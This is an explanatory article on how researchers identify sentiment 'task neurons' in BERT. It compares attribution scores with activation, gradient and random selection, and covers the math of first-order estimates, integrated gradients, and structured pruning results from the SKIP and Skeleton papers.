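# Finding the task neurons of BERT: attribution scores compared with activation, gradient and random selection

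## What is a task neuron, and how can one be looked for in BERT?

Task neurons are the units a language model needs for a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. A language model is a large network of simple numerical units. Developers train it on general text before anyone gives it a specific task, and nobody assigns roles to the units in advance, so researchers try to find out afterwards which units matter for which task. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) mentions several uses for this knowledge, including correcting a model's biases and making models smaller by deleting units they don't need.

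In *SKIP*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) aimed to make a smaller and faster model. They ranked the neurons of the language model BERT by their importance to a task and deleted the low-ranked ones. They revised and renamed the paper twice, as *Skeleton* in October 2024 and as *Unplug and Play Language Models* in August 2025. *Skeleton* also compared four ways to choose which half of the neurons to keep: attribution, two simpler measures (activation and gradient), and random selection. Attribution worked best, and the two simpler measures did no better than random selection.

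### BERT and its neurons

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the model in *BERT* (2018). BERT reads a whole text at once and fills in missing words, rather than writing a continuation as a chatbot does. The comparison uses BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, which has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Text enters BERT as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. BERT turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers, one after another. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect a nearby "river". The feed-forward network (FFN) then works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix of weights to get 3,072 numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each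 of them, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768. In symbols,

FFN(x) = GELU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

where x is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. BERT then adds this output to the vector that entered the FFN, so the FFN amends the vector and does not replace it.

The nonlinear function is the Gaussian Error Linear Unit (GELU), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) defined in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. A large positive input passes almost unchanged (3 becomes 2.996), while 1 becomes 0.84 and −1 becomes −0.16. The older function ReLU sets every negative input to zero, whereas GELU usually turns it into a small negative value. As a result, few neurons in BERT ever output exactly zero.

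Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" for a single dimension of any component's output, so a BERT-base layer has 768 neurons and each attention head has 64. The relevant neurons here are in the FFNs. BERT-base has 3,072 intermediate neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. The FFN matrices hold about 57 million weights, half of the model's total. Yang and colleagues also prune the 768 outputs of each FFN's second matrix, which adds 9,216 candidates.

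### Sentiment as a missing word

Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT to fill gaps in text. They picked 15% of the token positions in each passage at random and trained the model to recover the original tokens from the context on both sides. They replaced four-fifths of these tokens with a special mask token, but left the rest unchanged or swapped in random tokens, because the mask token never appears in ordinary text. If "hairy" were masked in "my dog is hairy", for example, BERT would score every entry in its vocabulary as a candidate for the gap. The model also learned to tell whether one passage followed another. The passages came from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 3.3 billion words in all.

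Fine-tuning, the usual way to make a classifier out of BERT, adds a new output layer for the labels and adjusts all 110 million parameters on labelled examples. This changes the neurons one might want to study. An alternative is to phrase the classification as another gap to fill. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) formalises this method, which needs a pattern that wraps the input in a phrase with exactly one mask, and a vocabulary word to stand for each label. The model's score for a label is its score for that word at the mask. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

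For sentiment, Yang and colleagues put "Text:" before the review and "The sentiment of the text is" after it, followed by the mask token. The two label words are "positive" and "negative". Suppose BERT gives "positive" a score of 3.0 and "negative" 1.6 for a favourable review. The softmax over these two words gives "positive" a probability of 0.80, so the classifier outputs "positive".

They ran the comparison on two collections of film reviews:

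- **SST-2** comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) collected sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a set of nine language-understanding tests, included a version with only two labels, positive and negative. It has about 67,000 training examples and 1,800 test examples. There are more training examples than sentences in the treebank, so many of them must be fragments.
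- **IMDB** consists of whole reviews. Stanford distributes 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, and describes them as "highly polar", which means that lukewarm reviews are missing.

Both tasks are scored by accuracy, and guessing gets about 50% on either. They have the same subject, question and pair of answers, so a result that holds on both is better evidence about film sentiment than about tasks in general.

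### Prompt tuning

BERT would answer the gap question poorly without any training on the task, so the comparison uses a trained prompt to adapt it. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed placing a few artificial vectors in front of the vectors of the real tokens and training only those, while every weight of the model stays fixed. The procedure runs labelled examples through the model, calculates how a small change in each number of the prompt would alter the error, and adjusts the prompt to reduce the error.

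The artificial vectors have the same length as token vectors, but they need not match any word in the vocabulary, because training can move them anywhere. Lester and colleagues looked at the vocabulary entries nearest to their trained prompts. When they had started a prompt from the label words, those words were usually still the nearest after training. They could not otherwise interpret the prompts.

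*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) defines the number of new parameters as the length of the prompt times the length of a vector. Yang and colleagues used 20 vectors, so a BERT-base prompt has 20 × 768 = 15,360 trainable numbers, about one for every 7,000 in the model. With so few trainable numbers, a small model loses some accuracy. In *Skeleton*, prompt tuning of the complete BERT-base reached 89.36% on SST-2 and 88.56% on IMDB, against 92.39% and 92.50% for fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues had found the same pattern in the T5 family of models, where prompt tuning matched fine-tuning only at around 11 billion parameters.

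The frozen weights are an advantage when searching for task neurons. Each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights from pretraining, so whatever it contributes to the sentiment task was available before the model was given that task. The prompt can still change a neuron's activation on a given review, because it changes the vectors that reach the neuron through attention.

### Activation and gradient

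The two simpler measures in the comparison rest on two numbers that one can read off for any neuron while BERT processes a review.

A neuron's activation, h, is its value on a given token. Its gradient, g, is the rate at which the model's score for an answer changes as h changes. The following example uses invented numbers for two intermediate neurons on one token of the review above, for which the probability of "positive" was 0.80. Neuron A receives an input of 3.0, so its activation after the GELU is about 3.00. Raising that activation by 0.1 and leaving everything else alone increases the probability from 0.800 to 0.801, so the gradient is about 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. Neuron B receives an input of 0.5 and has an activation of about 0.35. Raising its activation by the same 0.1 increases the probability to 0.820, so its gradient is about 0.2.

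| | Activation h | Gradient g |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3.00 | 0.01 |
| Neuron B | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Ranking by activation puts A first, while ranking by gradient puts B first. The attribution score multiplies the activation by the gradient. When the gradient is negative, raising the neuron's value makes the answer less likely.

Strictly, the gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients for all neurons in a single backward pass, so there is no need to nudge each neuron separately. The activation and the gradient are each specific to one neuron on one token of one text. A review of 30 tokens produces more than a million activations among the intermediate neurons, so ranking the neurons requires combining the values from many reviews into one number per neuron.

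### Removing neurons and keeping them

A ranking is only a guess about importance until someone tests it by intervening in the model. The basic intervention is ablation, which means fixing a neuron's value at zero, or at some other constant, and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Structured pruning goes further and deletes the neuron from the weight matrices. For an intermediate neuron, this means removing one column of W₁, one constant in b₁ and one row of W₂, or 1,537 numbers in total. The output is exactly the same as with the neuron fixed at zero, but the matrices are smaller and the computation is faster.

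Researchers score neurons individually and then test the highest-scoring ones as a set, because there are too many possible sets to try them all. The number of ways to choose half of 36,864 neurons has about 11,000 digits, and Sajjad and colleagues note that searching for the best group by ablation is computationally intractable.

There are two ways to test such a set. The first is to remove it and see whether the task fails, which tests whether the set is necessary. Sajjad and colleagues describe the standard form, which is to delete neurons from the top of the ranking downwards and check that accuracy falls further than when randomly chosen neurons are deleted. For example, *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) ranked neurons on IMDB with the help of tuned prompts, then disturbed them in that order in a model adapted by a different method, BitFit,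 which trains only the constants such as b₁ and b₂. Accuracy dropped as more neurons were disturbed.

The other way is to keep the set, delete all the other neurons and see whether the model can still do the task. This tests sufficiency, and the BERT comparison uses this kind of test. Yang and colleagues used each method to choose half of the FFN neurons to keep, trained the prompt on what remained, and tracked accuracy over 50 rounds of training. They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores and counted high accuracy afterwards as success, though their phrase "prune the top 50% of task neurons" could be taken to mean the opposite.

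The tests of sufficiency and necessity can disagree. If two groups of neurons carry the same information about sentiment, the model can do the task with either one alone, so each group is sufficient but not necessary. The opposite happens if the task needs two different pieces of information and a group carries only one of them. The model then fails when the group is removed, but also when only the group is kept. High accuracy with only half of BERT kept therefore does not prove that the model would fail without that half.

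### The definition of task neurons

In the latest version of their paper, Yang and colleagues define task neurons as a subset of the model's parameters that scores as well on the task as the whole model, to within a small margin ε. This definition matches the test they ran. It refers to parameters because keeping or removing a neuron means keeping or removing its row and column of weights.

This definition applies to a set of neurons and gives little information about any single member. Adding a few idle neurons to a sufficient set normally leaves it sufficient, so the idle neurons then count as task neurons too. The complete model trivially satisfies the definition. A set is interesting if it is small or does better than other sets of the same size. Work on "skill neurons" starts from individual neurons instead. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*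 uses the term only for the neurons with the highest predictivity for a task, which is computed separately for each neuron.

The definition also doesn't require the set to be unique. Two halves of BERT with no neurons in common could both come within ε of the full model's accuracy, and both would then be task neurons for sentiment, even if one had been chosen at random. Nor must the set be exclusive to one task. The neurons that keep SST-2 accuracy high may be equally useful for sorting news stories by topic, or for processing English text of any kind.

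## How does an attribution score rank neurons?

An attribution score estimates how much setting a neuron to zero would lower the model's score for an answer. Measuring this directly by ablation takes a separate run for each neuron on each review, so testing the 36,864 intermediate neurons on 20 reviews takes 737,280 runs. Attribution takes only 20 forward and 20 backward passes, but its results are approximate.

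### The first-order estimate

Consider one neuron on one token. With the text and the weights fixed, the model's score for the correct answer depends on the neuron's activation h, and F(h) can stand for that score. The gradient g is the slope of F at the neuron's current value. If F kept the same slope all the way back to zero, removing the neuron would lower the score by the slope times the distance:

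F(h) − F(0) ≈ h × g.

A positive product means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means removing the neuron would strengthen the answer. A neuron with a negative activation, which GELU often produces, can also support the answer. If its gradient is negative too, the product is positive, and raising the activation to zero would weaken the answer.

The next table adds a neuron C to neurons A and B from the earlier invented example, in which BERT gave "positive" a probability of 0.80.

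| | Activation h | Gradient g | Attribution h × g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Neuron B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Neuron C | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Activation ranks A first, gradient ranks C first and attribution ranks B first. By this estimate, removing B would lower the probability to about 0.73, compared with 0.77 for A and 0.79 for C. The answer is very sensitive to C, but C's activation is already so close to zero that removing C changes little.

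The estimate is exact if F is a straight line between 0 and h. If F bends, Taylor's theorem gives the error:

F(0) = F(h) − h × g + ½h² × F″(ξ),

where F″ is the rate at which the slope changes and ξ is some point between 0 and h. The attribution score leaves out the last term. For a given amount of bending, that term grows with the square of the activation, so it would be over 70 times larger for neuron A than for neuron B. The estimate is therefore riskiest for neurons with large activations.

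### Saturation and joint effects

A few small functions show when the estimate is accurate and how it fails. The second is from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

| Score F | Activations | Estimate h × g | Actual fall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.1h | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − h) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(h − 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| h₁ × h₂ | 2 and 3 | 6 for each | 6 for both together |
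| the smaller of 1 and h₁ + h₂ | 1 and 1 | 0 for each | 1 for both together |

The estimate is exact for the straight line in the first row. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − h) rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1, then saturates, meaning that it stays flat. At h = 2 the slope is zero, so the estimate is zero, although the whole score depends on the neuron. ReLU(h − 1) produces the opposite error, because it is flat up to h = 1 and steep afterwards. At h = 1.1, the estimate extends the steep slope back to zero and is 11 times the neuron's actual effect.

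In the last two rows, the neurons act jointly. For h₁ × h₂, each estimate is correct by itself, since removing either neuron lowers the score from 6 to 0. But the estimates add up to 12, twice the drop from removing both. In the last row, either neuron can substitute for the other. Removing one doesn't change the score, so an estimate of zero is correct for each, but removing both eliminates the whole score. Ablating the neurons one at a time would also miss this. Such cases matter for pruning, which removes thousands of neurons based on scores that describe each one individually.

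### Three earlier uses of the formula

The approximation dates from 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for units to trim from small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid a separate run for each unit, they multiplied each unit's output o by a factor α, so that the next layer receives α × o. Setting α = 1 leaves the unit unchanged, and α = 0 removes it. They estimated the relevance as −∂E/∂α at α = 1, where E is the error.

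Mozer and Smolensky's estimate is activation times gradient, apart from its sign, although they do not write it that way. The switch α affects the network only through the product α × o, so the chain rule gives ∂E/∂α = o × ∂E/∂o at α = 1. Their estimate is therefore −o × ∂E/∂o. It has a minus sign because they measured error, which rises when a useful unit is removed, whereas the BERT score uses support for the correct answer, which falls.

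One test used a trained network with four inputs, of which only input A was needed. The true relevance of A was 5.36 and the estimate was 0.46, while the other three inputs were near zero on both measures. The estimate for A was less than a tenth of the true value, as one might expect in a trained network whose units are close to saturation. This doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores, because A still scored highest. In another test, a network had to sort trains into two groups by seven features, and either of two different pairs of features was enough. Trimming by estimated relevance left one of these pairs in all 100 runs, while random removal would do so 9.5% of the time.

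The choice of error measure affected the ranking. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network in which one hidden unit handled a rule that covered 15 cases and another handled a single exception. When they measured error as the plain distance from the target, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, which they had used for training, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the units in the wrong order. The slope of squared error approaches zero as the output approaches the target, so the cases the network had learned best contributed least to the scores.

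The product reappeared in pruning research in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016), which used it to choose whole feature maps to remove from image networks. A feature map is the grid of values that one filter produces as it scans an image. The researchers derived their "Taylor criterion" by applying the expansion above to the loss that training minimises. They dropped the remainder mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because ReLU tends to keep it small. They removed one feature map at a time, retrained the network and recomputed the scores, so that the scores of the remaining maps could reflect earlier removals. Mozer and Smolensky had done the same with single units.

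The third use was explaining individual predictions. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. They found that this improved on maps of the gradient alone, which researchers used to show the pixels an image classifier relied on. In *Skeleton*, Yang, Moon and colleagues (2024) cite this paper as the source of their attribution technique.

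Shrikumar and colleagues wrote the cited paper to recommend a different method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input and so can give credit where the gradient is zero. They tested it on a network that had to detect whether two short patterns were both present in a DNA sequence. DeepLIFT found both patterns, while gradient times input missed one.

### The score for BERT

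The BERT version applies the product to hidden neurons. For one neuron on one token of one review, Yang and colleagues compute

|h × ∂P/∂h|,

where P is the logit of the correct label, meaning the score for "positive" or "negative" before the softmax. The model runs with its trained prompt in place. A review of K tokens gives K such values for each neuron. They average these over the tokens and then add up the averages over the examples:

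A = Σⱼ (1/Kⱼ) Σₖ |hⱼₖ × gⱼₖ|,

where j runs over the examples and k over the tokens of each example. Sorting the neurons by A gives the ranking.

They used only 20 training examples for each task. In *SKIP*, they had tried 10, 20, 50 and 100 examples on IMDB and on a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning. Scores from 10 or 20 examples gave about the same final accuracy as scores from 100.

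Averaging over tokens gives a long review the same weight as a short phrase, but it also dilutes the scores of neurons that respond to only a few words. Suppose a neuron has a product of 2 on "dreadful" and 0 on every other token. In a review of 200 tokens, its average is 0.01. A neuron with a product of 0.02 on every token scores twice as much, which is the right order for this review because the first-order effect of removing it from the whole review is also twice as large (200 × 0.02 = 4, compared with 2). But in a phrase of ten tokens, the same response to "dreadful" averages 0.2, so its weight in the total depends on the length of the text around it.

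The two versions also take the gradient of different outputs, a probability in *SKIP* and the logit in *Skeleton*. With a softmax over the two label words, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit of the correct word is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.80 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Scores based on probability therefore give a review that BERT classifies with 99% confidence about a sixteenth of the weight of one it classifies with 80% confidence. Using the logit avoids this problem, which squared error also caused in 1988.

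But a neuron can raise a label's logit without influencing the choice between the labels, a drawback that Shrikumar and colleagues point out for softmax outputs in general. In the earlier example, scores of 3.0 for "positive" and 1.6 for "negative" gave a probability of 0.80. If a neuron adds 1.0 to both, removing it leaves 2.0 and 0.6, and the probability is still 0.80, yet the neuron's attribution to the logit of "positive" is 1.0. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the average weight over all the classes, which cancels such shared contributions. The formula in *Skeleton* has no such correction, so it can give high scores to neurons that favour both label words over the rest of the vocabulary.

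### Signed and absolute scores

*SKIP* uses the signed product h × g, while *Skeleton* and the 2025 version take its absolute value before averaging and adding. This change can reverse a ranking, as the example of three invented neurons shows. The entries are average products for the correct label on one favourable and one unfavourable review.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Signed total | Absolute total |
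|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neuron Q | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Neuron R | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

(The absolute totals assume that each neuron's product has the same sign on all the tokens of a review.)

The signed ranking is P, Q, R, and the absolute ranking is Q, R, P. Pruning deletes the lowest-scoring neurons, so the signed ranking removes R first. That seems sensible, because R works against the correct answer on both reviews. The absolute ranking keeps R and deletes P, the only one of the three that helps consistently.

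Neuron Q is harder to judge. It might push every review towards "positive", which helps on favourable reviews and hurts on unfavourable ones. Q would then be no use for telling the two apart, and its signed score of zero would be right. Or Q might carry real information that the model uses well on some texts and badly on others. Deleting it would then change many individual predictions, and the signed score would wrongly group it with neurons that do nothing. The absolute score keeps Q in both cases.

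Molchanov and colleagues had a further reason to drop the sign. They noted that after enough training, the product of activation and gradient averages about zero for every unit. Scaling a unit's activation has the same effect as scaling its outgoing weights, and training would already have made those weights slightly larger or smaller if that could still reduce the average loss. The signed average is therefore a poor measure of importance. The average absolute value still differs between units. If the products follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is about 0.80σ, so units whose effects vary more from case to case score higher. In their experiments, pruning by the absolute change in loss gave better accuracy than pruning by the signed change.

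This reasoning does not directly apply to BERT. Prompt tuning leaves the neurons' weights frozen, so nothing has balanced each neuron's effect on the sentiment task. The score also differentiates a logit that training does not minimize, so a signed average could well be informative. Neither *SKIP* nor *Skeleton* compares the two versions of the score in the same setup.

The two formulas also take the absolute value at different steps. Molchanov and colleagues average the signed products over all the positions in a feature map and then take the absolute value for that image, while Yang and colleagues take it on every token. Suppose a neuron has a product of +0.2 on one token of a two-token text and −0.2 on the other. Deleting the neuron removes it from both tokens at once, and to first order the two effects cancel. Molchanov's order of operations gives a score of 0, which matches, but the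 BERT formula gives 0.2. The BERT score therefore no longer estimates what ablation would do to a review. Multiplied by the number of tokens, it is an upper limit on the size of the first-order effect, and the limit is close only for neurons whose products have the same sign throughout the text.

### Integrated gradients

The errors from saturation arise because the score uses the slope at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed using the average slope along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline that stands for the absence of the input, such as a black image or a vector of zeros for a word, and moves all the inputs to their actual values in a straight line. For hidden neurons with a baseline of zero, the attribution of neuron i is

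IGᵢ = hᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αh)/∂hᵢ dα,

where h now stands for the whole list of activations and α runs from 0 (all neurons at zero) to 1 (all at their current values). In practice, one computes the gradient at a number of points along the path and averages.

For 1 − ReLU(1 − h) at h = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct answer, 1. For ReLU(h − 1) at h = 1.1, the method correctly gives 0.1. It gives 3 to each neuron in the product of 2 and 3, and 0.5 to each of the two neurons that back each other up. In every case the attributions add up to the total change in the score. This property is called completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) explain it in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* as a full accounting of the change, in which each attribution is one share.

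Even a fair share of the score can differ from the effect of deleting an input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole score of 1 to the first input and nothing to the second, because the first is smaller along the whole path. Removing the second input would still reduce the score to 0, so pruning it because it received no credit would be a serious mistake. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

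They defend their choice of path with a list of axioms. For instance, if changing one input alone changes the output, that input must receive some credit, and inputs that play identical roles must receive equal credit. The straight line is the only single path that always satisfies the second condition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that these proofs are limited because each fixes the class of permitted methods and the path in advance.

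The other drawback is the amount of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient calculations at 20 to 300 per input, so 20 reviews would take 400 to 6,000 passes, compared with 20 for the simple product. This extra computation would be unnecessary for a single neuron. If only one neuron changes along the path, the integral equals F(h) − F(0) exactly, and one ordinary ablation gives the same number. Integrated gradients saves computation only when many neurons change together along the same path.

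### How straight is the line in practice?

Whether BERT needs this repair depends on how far F departs from a straight line over the distances involved. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured this in seven language models, including BERT-base, BERT-large and two sizes of Llama 2. They gave the models factual questions with a one-word answer, such as the capital of Japan. They then shifted the activation of one FFN neuron at a time by −10 to +10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct word.

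The probability changed almost linearly with the activation over the whole range, and more so for smaller shifts. Zhao and colleagues counted a neuron as linear if the correlation between activation and probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. By this standard, 92% of the sampled neurons were linear in BERT-base, 97% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 92% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The lowest figure was 65%, for Qwen2.5-7B. Most activations in these models lie between −10 and 10, so setting a neuron to zero usually stays within the range they tested. Severe saturation like that in the small examples therefore seems uncommon for single neurons in BERT, at least on factual questions.

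A straight line helps only if the gradient gives its slope. Averaged over the models, the absolute values of the gradient and the measured slope had a correlation of 0.96, but with the signs included, the correlation was −0.43. Zhao and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation raised this correlation to 0.9998 for BERT-base and 0.81 for the smaller Llama 2.

This is odd, because the slope of a straight line is its gradient, whatever the sign of the activation. Perhaps the shifts changed the size of each activation, so that a positive shift moved a negative activation further below zero, though Zhao and colleagues do not describe them that way. If so, the measured slope times the size of the activation would equal h × g, including its sign. Until someone settles the point, the study is better evidence for the absolute score in *Skeleton* than for the signed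 one in *SKIP*.

In the study's timings on the smaller Llama 2, the gradient took 0.15 seconds and integrated gradients took 19.3 seconds, about 130 times as long. Integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.74 with the measured slopes in BERT-base, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because the method estimates a neuron's share of a total change rather than the local slope.

Zhao and colleagues then shifted up to 4,096 neurons at once, each by at most 0.5 and in the direction that should favour the correct word. They predicted the result by adding up the single-neuron slopes. The correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as more neurons were shifted, but stayed at 0.7 or above in both BERT-base and the smaller Llama 2. With shifts of up to 2, it stayed above 0.8 in BERT-base and above 0.5 in Llama 2. In BERT-base, 4,096 neurons are one-ninth of the intermediate neurons.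 The experiment did not test a change as large as deleting half of the intermediate neurons, which moves 18,432 of them to zero at once, some upwards and some downwards.

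## How are the scores turned into a smaller BERT?

Yang and colleagues delete the low-scoring neurons between two rounds of prompt tuning. The steps are:

1. Train a prompt of 20 vectors on the complete model.
2. Score the FFN neurons with that prompt in place.
3. Put the neurons of all 12 layers into a single ranking.
4. Find the largest share of neurons that the model can lose without its validation accuracy falling by more than one percentage point, and delete that share from the bottom of the ranking.
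5. Train the prompt again on the smaller model.

The scores reflect how the model runs when they are computed. Without the first round, which trains the prompt, they would describe a BERT that cannot yet do the task. Yang and colleagues found that skipping this round lowered the final accuracy.

The single ranking sets no quota for each layer, so one layer can lose most of its neurons while another loses almost none. Scores from different layers are comparable because they all estimate an effect on the model's output for the correct label. But the ranking mixes two kinds of neuron, the 3,072 intermediate neurons and the 768 outputs of each FFN. Each output is a weighted sum of the intermediate activations plus a constant. By the chain rule, the signed products of a layer's intermediate neurons therefore add up to the same total as those of its outputs, apart from the constants. There are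 four times as many intermediate neurons, so their average score is a quarter as large. This holds exactly for the signed score in *SKIP*, but the two totals can differ with the absolute values in *Skeleton*.

### Deleting rows and columns

A small FFN shows what happens to the matrices. It takes a vector of two numbers, has three intermediate neurons and returns two numbers. The constants are zero, and ReLU replaces GELU to keep the numbers whole.

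```
W₁ = | 1   0   3 |        W₂ = | 1   0 |
     | 1   1  −1 |             | 0   2 |
                               | 1   1 |
```

For the input (1, 2), the intermediate activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is (4, 5). The model adds the output to the input and passes on (5, 7).

Suppose the second intermediate neuron has a low score. Its incoming weights are the second column of W₁, and its outgoing weights are the second row of W₂. Deleting the column requires deleting the row too, because W₂ would otherwise take three inputs but receive only two.

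```
W₁ = | 1   3 |            W₂ = | 1   0 |
     | 1  −1 |                 | 1   1 |
```

The activations are now (3, 1) and the output is (4, 1).

Now suppose the first output neuron also has a low score. Deleting it removes the first column of W₂ and leaves a single output, 1. The model has to add this output to an input of two numbers, so Yang and colleagues put a zero back in the empty place. The output becomes (0, 1), and the sum is (1, 3). The program has to record which place was empty, since (1, 0) would give the wrong sum, (2, 2).

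In BERT, zero recovery restores each FFN's output to 768 numbers by putting a zero in place of each deleted output neuron. The deleted neuron then adds nothing to its coordinate of the token's vector, so the FFN leaves the value from the attention part unchanged. Intermediate neurons need no zeros, because the only matrix that takes them as input has shrunk to match.

Removing two of the toy network's five neurons (40%) cut its matrices from 12 weights to 6 (50%), so the share of neurons removed can differ from the share of weights.

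### Searching for the pruning rate

*Skeleton* considers 21 pruning rates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and uses binary search to avoid testing them all. Suppose the complete model has a validation accuracy of 89.4%, so the pruned model must reach 88.4%. The pruned model might fail at 50%, pass at 20% and 35%, and then fail at 40%. The search would select 35% after four tests, and it never needs more than five. This method assumes that accuracy falls steadily as more neurons are removed. If a model failed at 50% but would have passed at 55%, the search would never test 55%.

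The text of the latest version defines p, the number that the search adjusts, as the share of neurons to keep, but the printed algorithm raises p after each success. Under that definition, the search would keep more neurons after every success and end with the complete model. The algorithm makes sense if p is the share removed, which also fits the reported results.

A one-point margin is narrow for the amount of validation data. *Skeleton* sets aside 10% of each training set for validation. TensorFlow lists 3,668 training pairs for MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. The validation set therefore has about 367 pairs, and three or four wrong answers can decide whether a rate passes.

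*SKIP* used a far looser margin of 20 points and searched in steps of 1%. The test came before the second round of tuning, so a model could pass despite a large loss of accuracy and then recover. On IMDB, raising the margin from 3 points to 30 increased the pruning rate from 15% to 38%, while the final accuracy stayed about the same. On MRPC, the rate varied between 10% and 22% with no steady trend. The second round of tuning can evidently recover much of the lost accuracy, so the final accuracy partly reflects how well a new prompt can use the remaining neurons.

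On IMDB, *Skeleton* removed about as many neurons from BERT with a one-point margin as *SKIP* did with a 20-point margin. The two versions differ in the score, the type of prompt and the wording around the review, so it is unclear which change let *Skeleton* remove that many neurons under the stricter margin.

### Accuracy and speed

On the two sentiment tasks, the pruned BERT-base models in *Skeleton* are about as accurate as the complete model with a tuned prompt.

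| Model and task | Fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Pruned model | Pruning rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 92.39% | 89.36% | 89.21% | 36.7% | 1.29 |
| BERT-base, IMDB | 92.50% | 88.56% | 88.65% | 38.3% | 1.30 |
| BERT-large, SST-2 | 92.77% | 91.28% | 92.19% | 35% | 1.34 |
| BERT-large, IMDB | 93.57% | 89.96% | 89.35% | 30% | 1.27 |

The rates of 36.7% and 38.3% are not multiples of 5%, but they match averages over three runs, such as 35%, 35% and 40%.

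BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters, according to Devlin and colleagues. Its pruned version gained almost a point on SST-2 and lost 0.6 points on IMDB. Removing 35% of its FFN neurons would delete roughly 90 million parameters and leave a model more than twice the size of an unpruned BERT-base.

The speed-ups are measured against the unpruned prompt-tuned model, which is slower than ordinary fine-tuned BERT because it also has to process the prompt. The prompt adds 20 tokens, so a 40-token text takes about 1.5 times the work. Pruning's 1.29-times speed-up reduces this to about 1.16 times, so on short texts the pruned model may still be slower than fine-tuned BERT, which is also three points more accurate on SST-2. On a 400-token review, the prompt adds only 5% more tokens, and the pruned model is faster than fine-tuned BERT.

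*SKIP* reports that its models run at up to 160% of the speed of fine-tuned ones. It uses prefix-tuning, a variant of prompt tuning that supplies trained vectors to every layer. It also covers RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, and gives accuracies for five datasets: SST-2, IMDB, MRPC, AGNews (classifying news stories by topic) and CB (deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

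| Model and task | Fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Prefix-tuning | *SKIP* | Pruning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 88.76% | 89.68% | 91.09% | 90.02% | 39.3% |
| BERT, IMDB | 91.35% | 90.96% | 92.76% | 91.88% | 36.7% |
| BERT, AGNews | 93.21% | 91.73% | 94.07% | 94.04% | 50.2% |
| BERT, MRPC | 84.52% | 71.19% | 76.81% | 78.47% | 19.3% |
| BERT, CB | 70.24% | 71.43% | 72.62% | 73.21% | 20.3% |
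| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.19% | 91.51% | 93.34% | 91.85% | 33.7% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 95.08% | 93.35% | 94.51% | 93.44% | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa, AGNews | 94.86% | 92.11% | 94.30% | 94.56% | 51.7% |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 86.39% | 73.24% | 78.91% | 80.08% | 26.7% |
| RoBERTa, CB | 87.46% | 70.83% | 69.64% | 71.95% | 52.3% |

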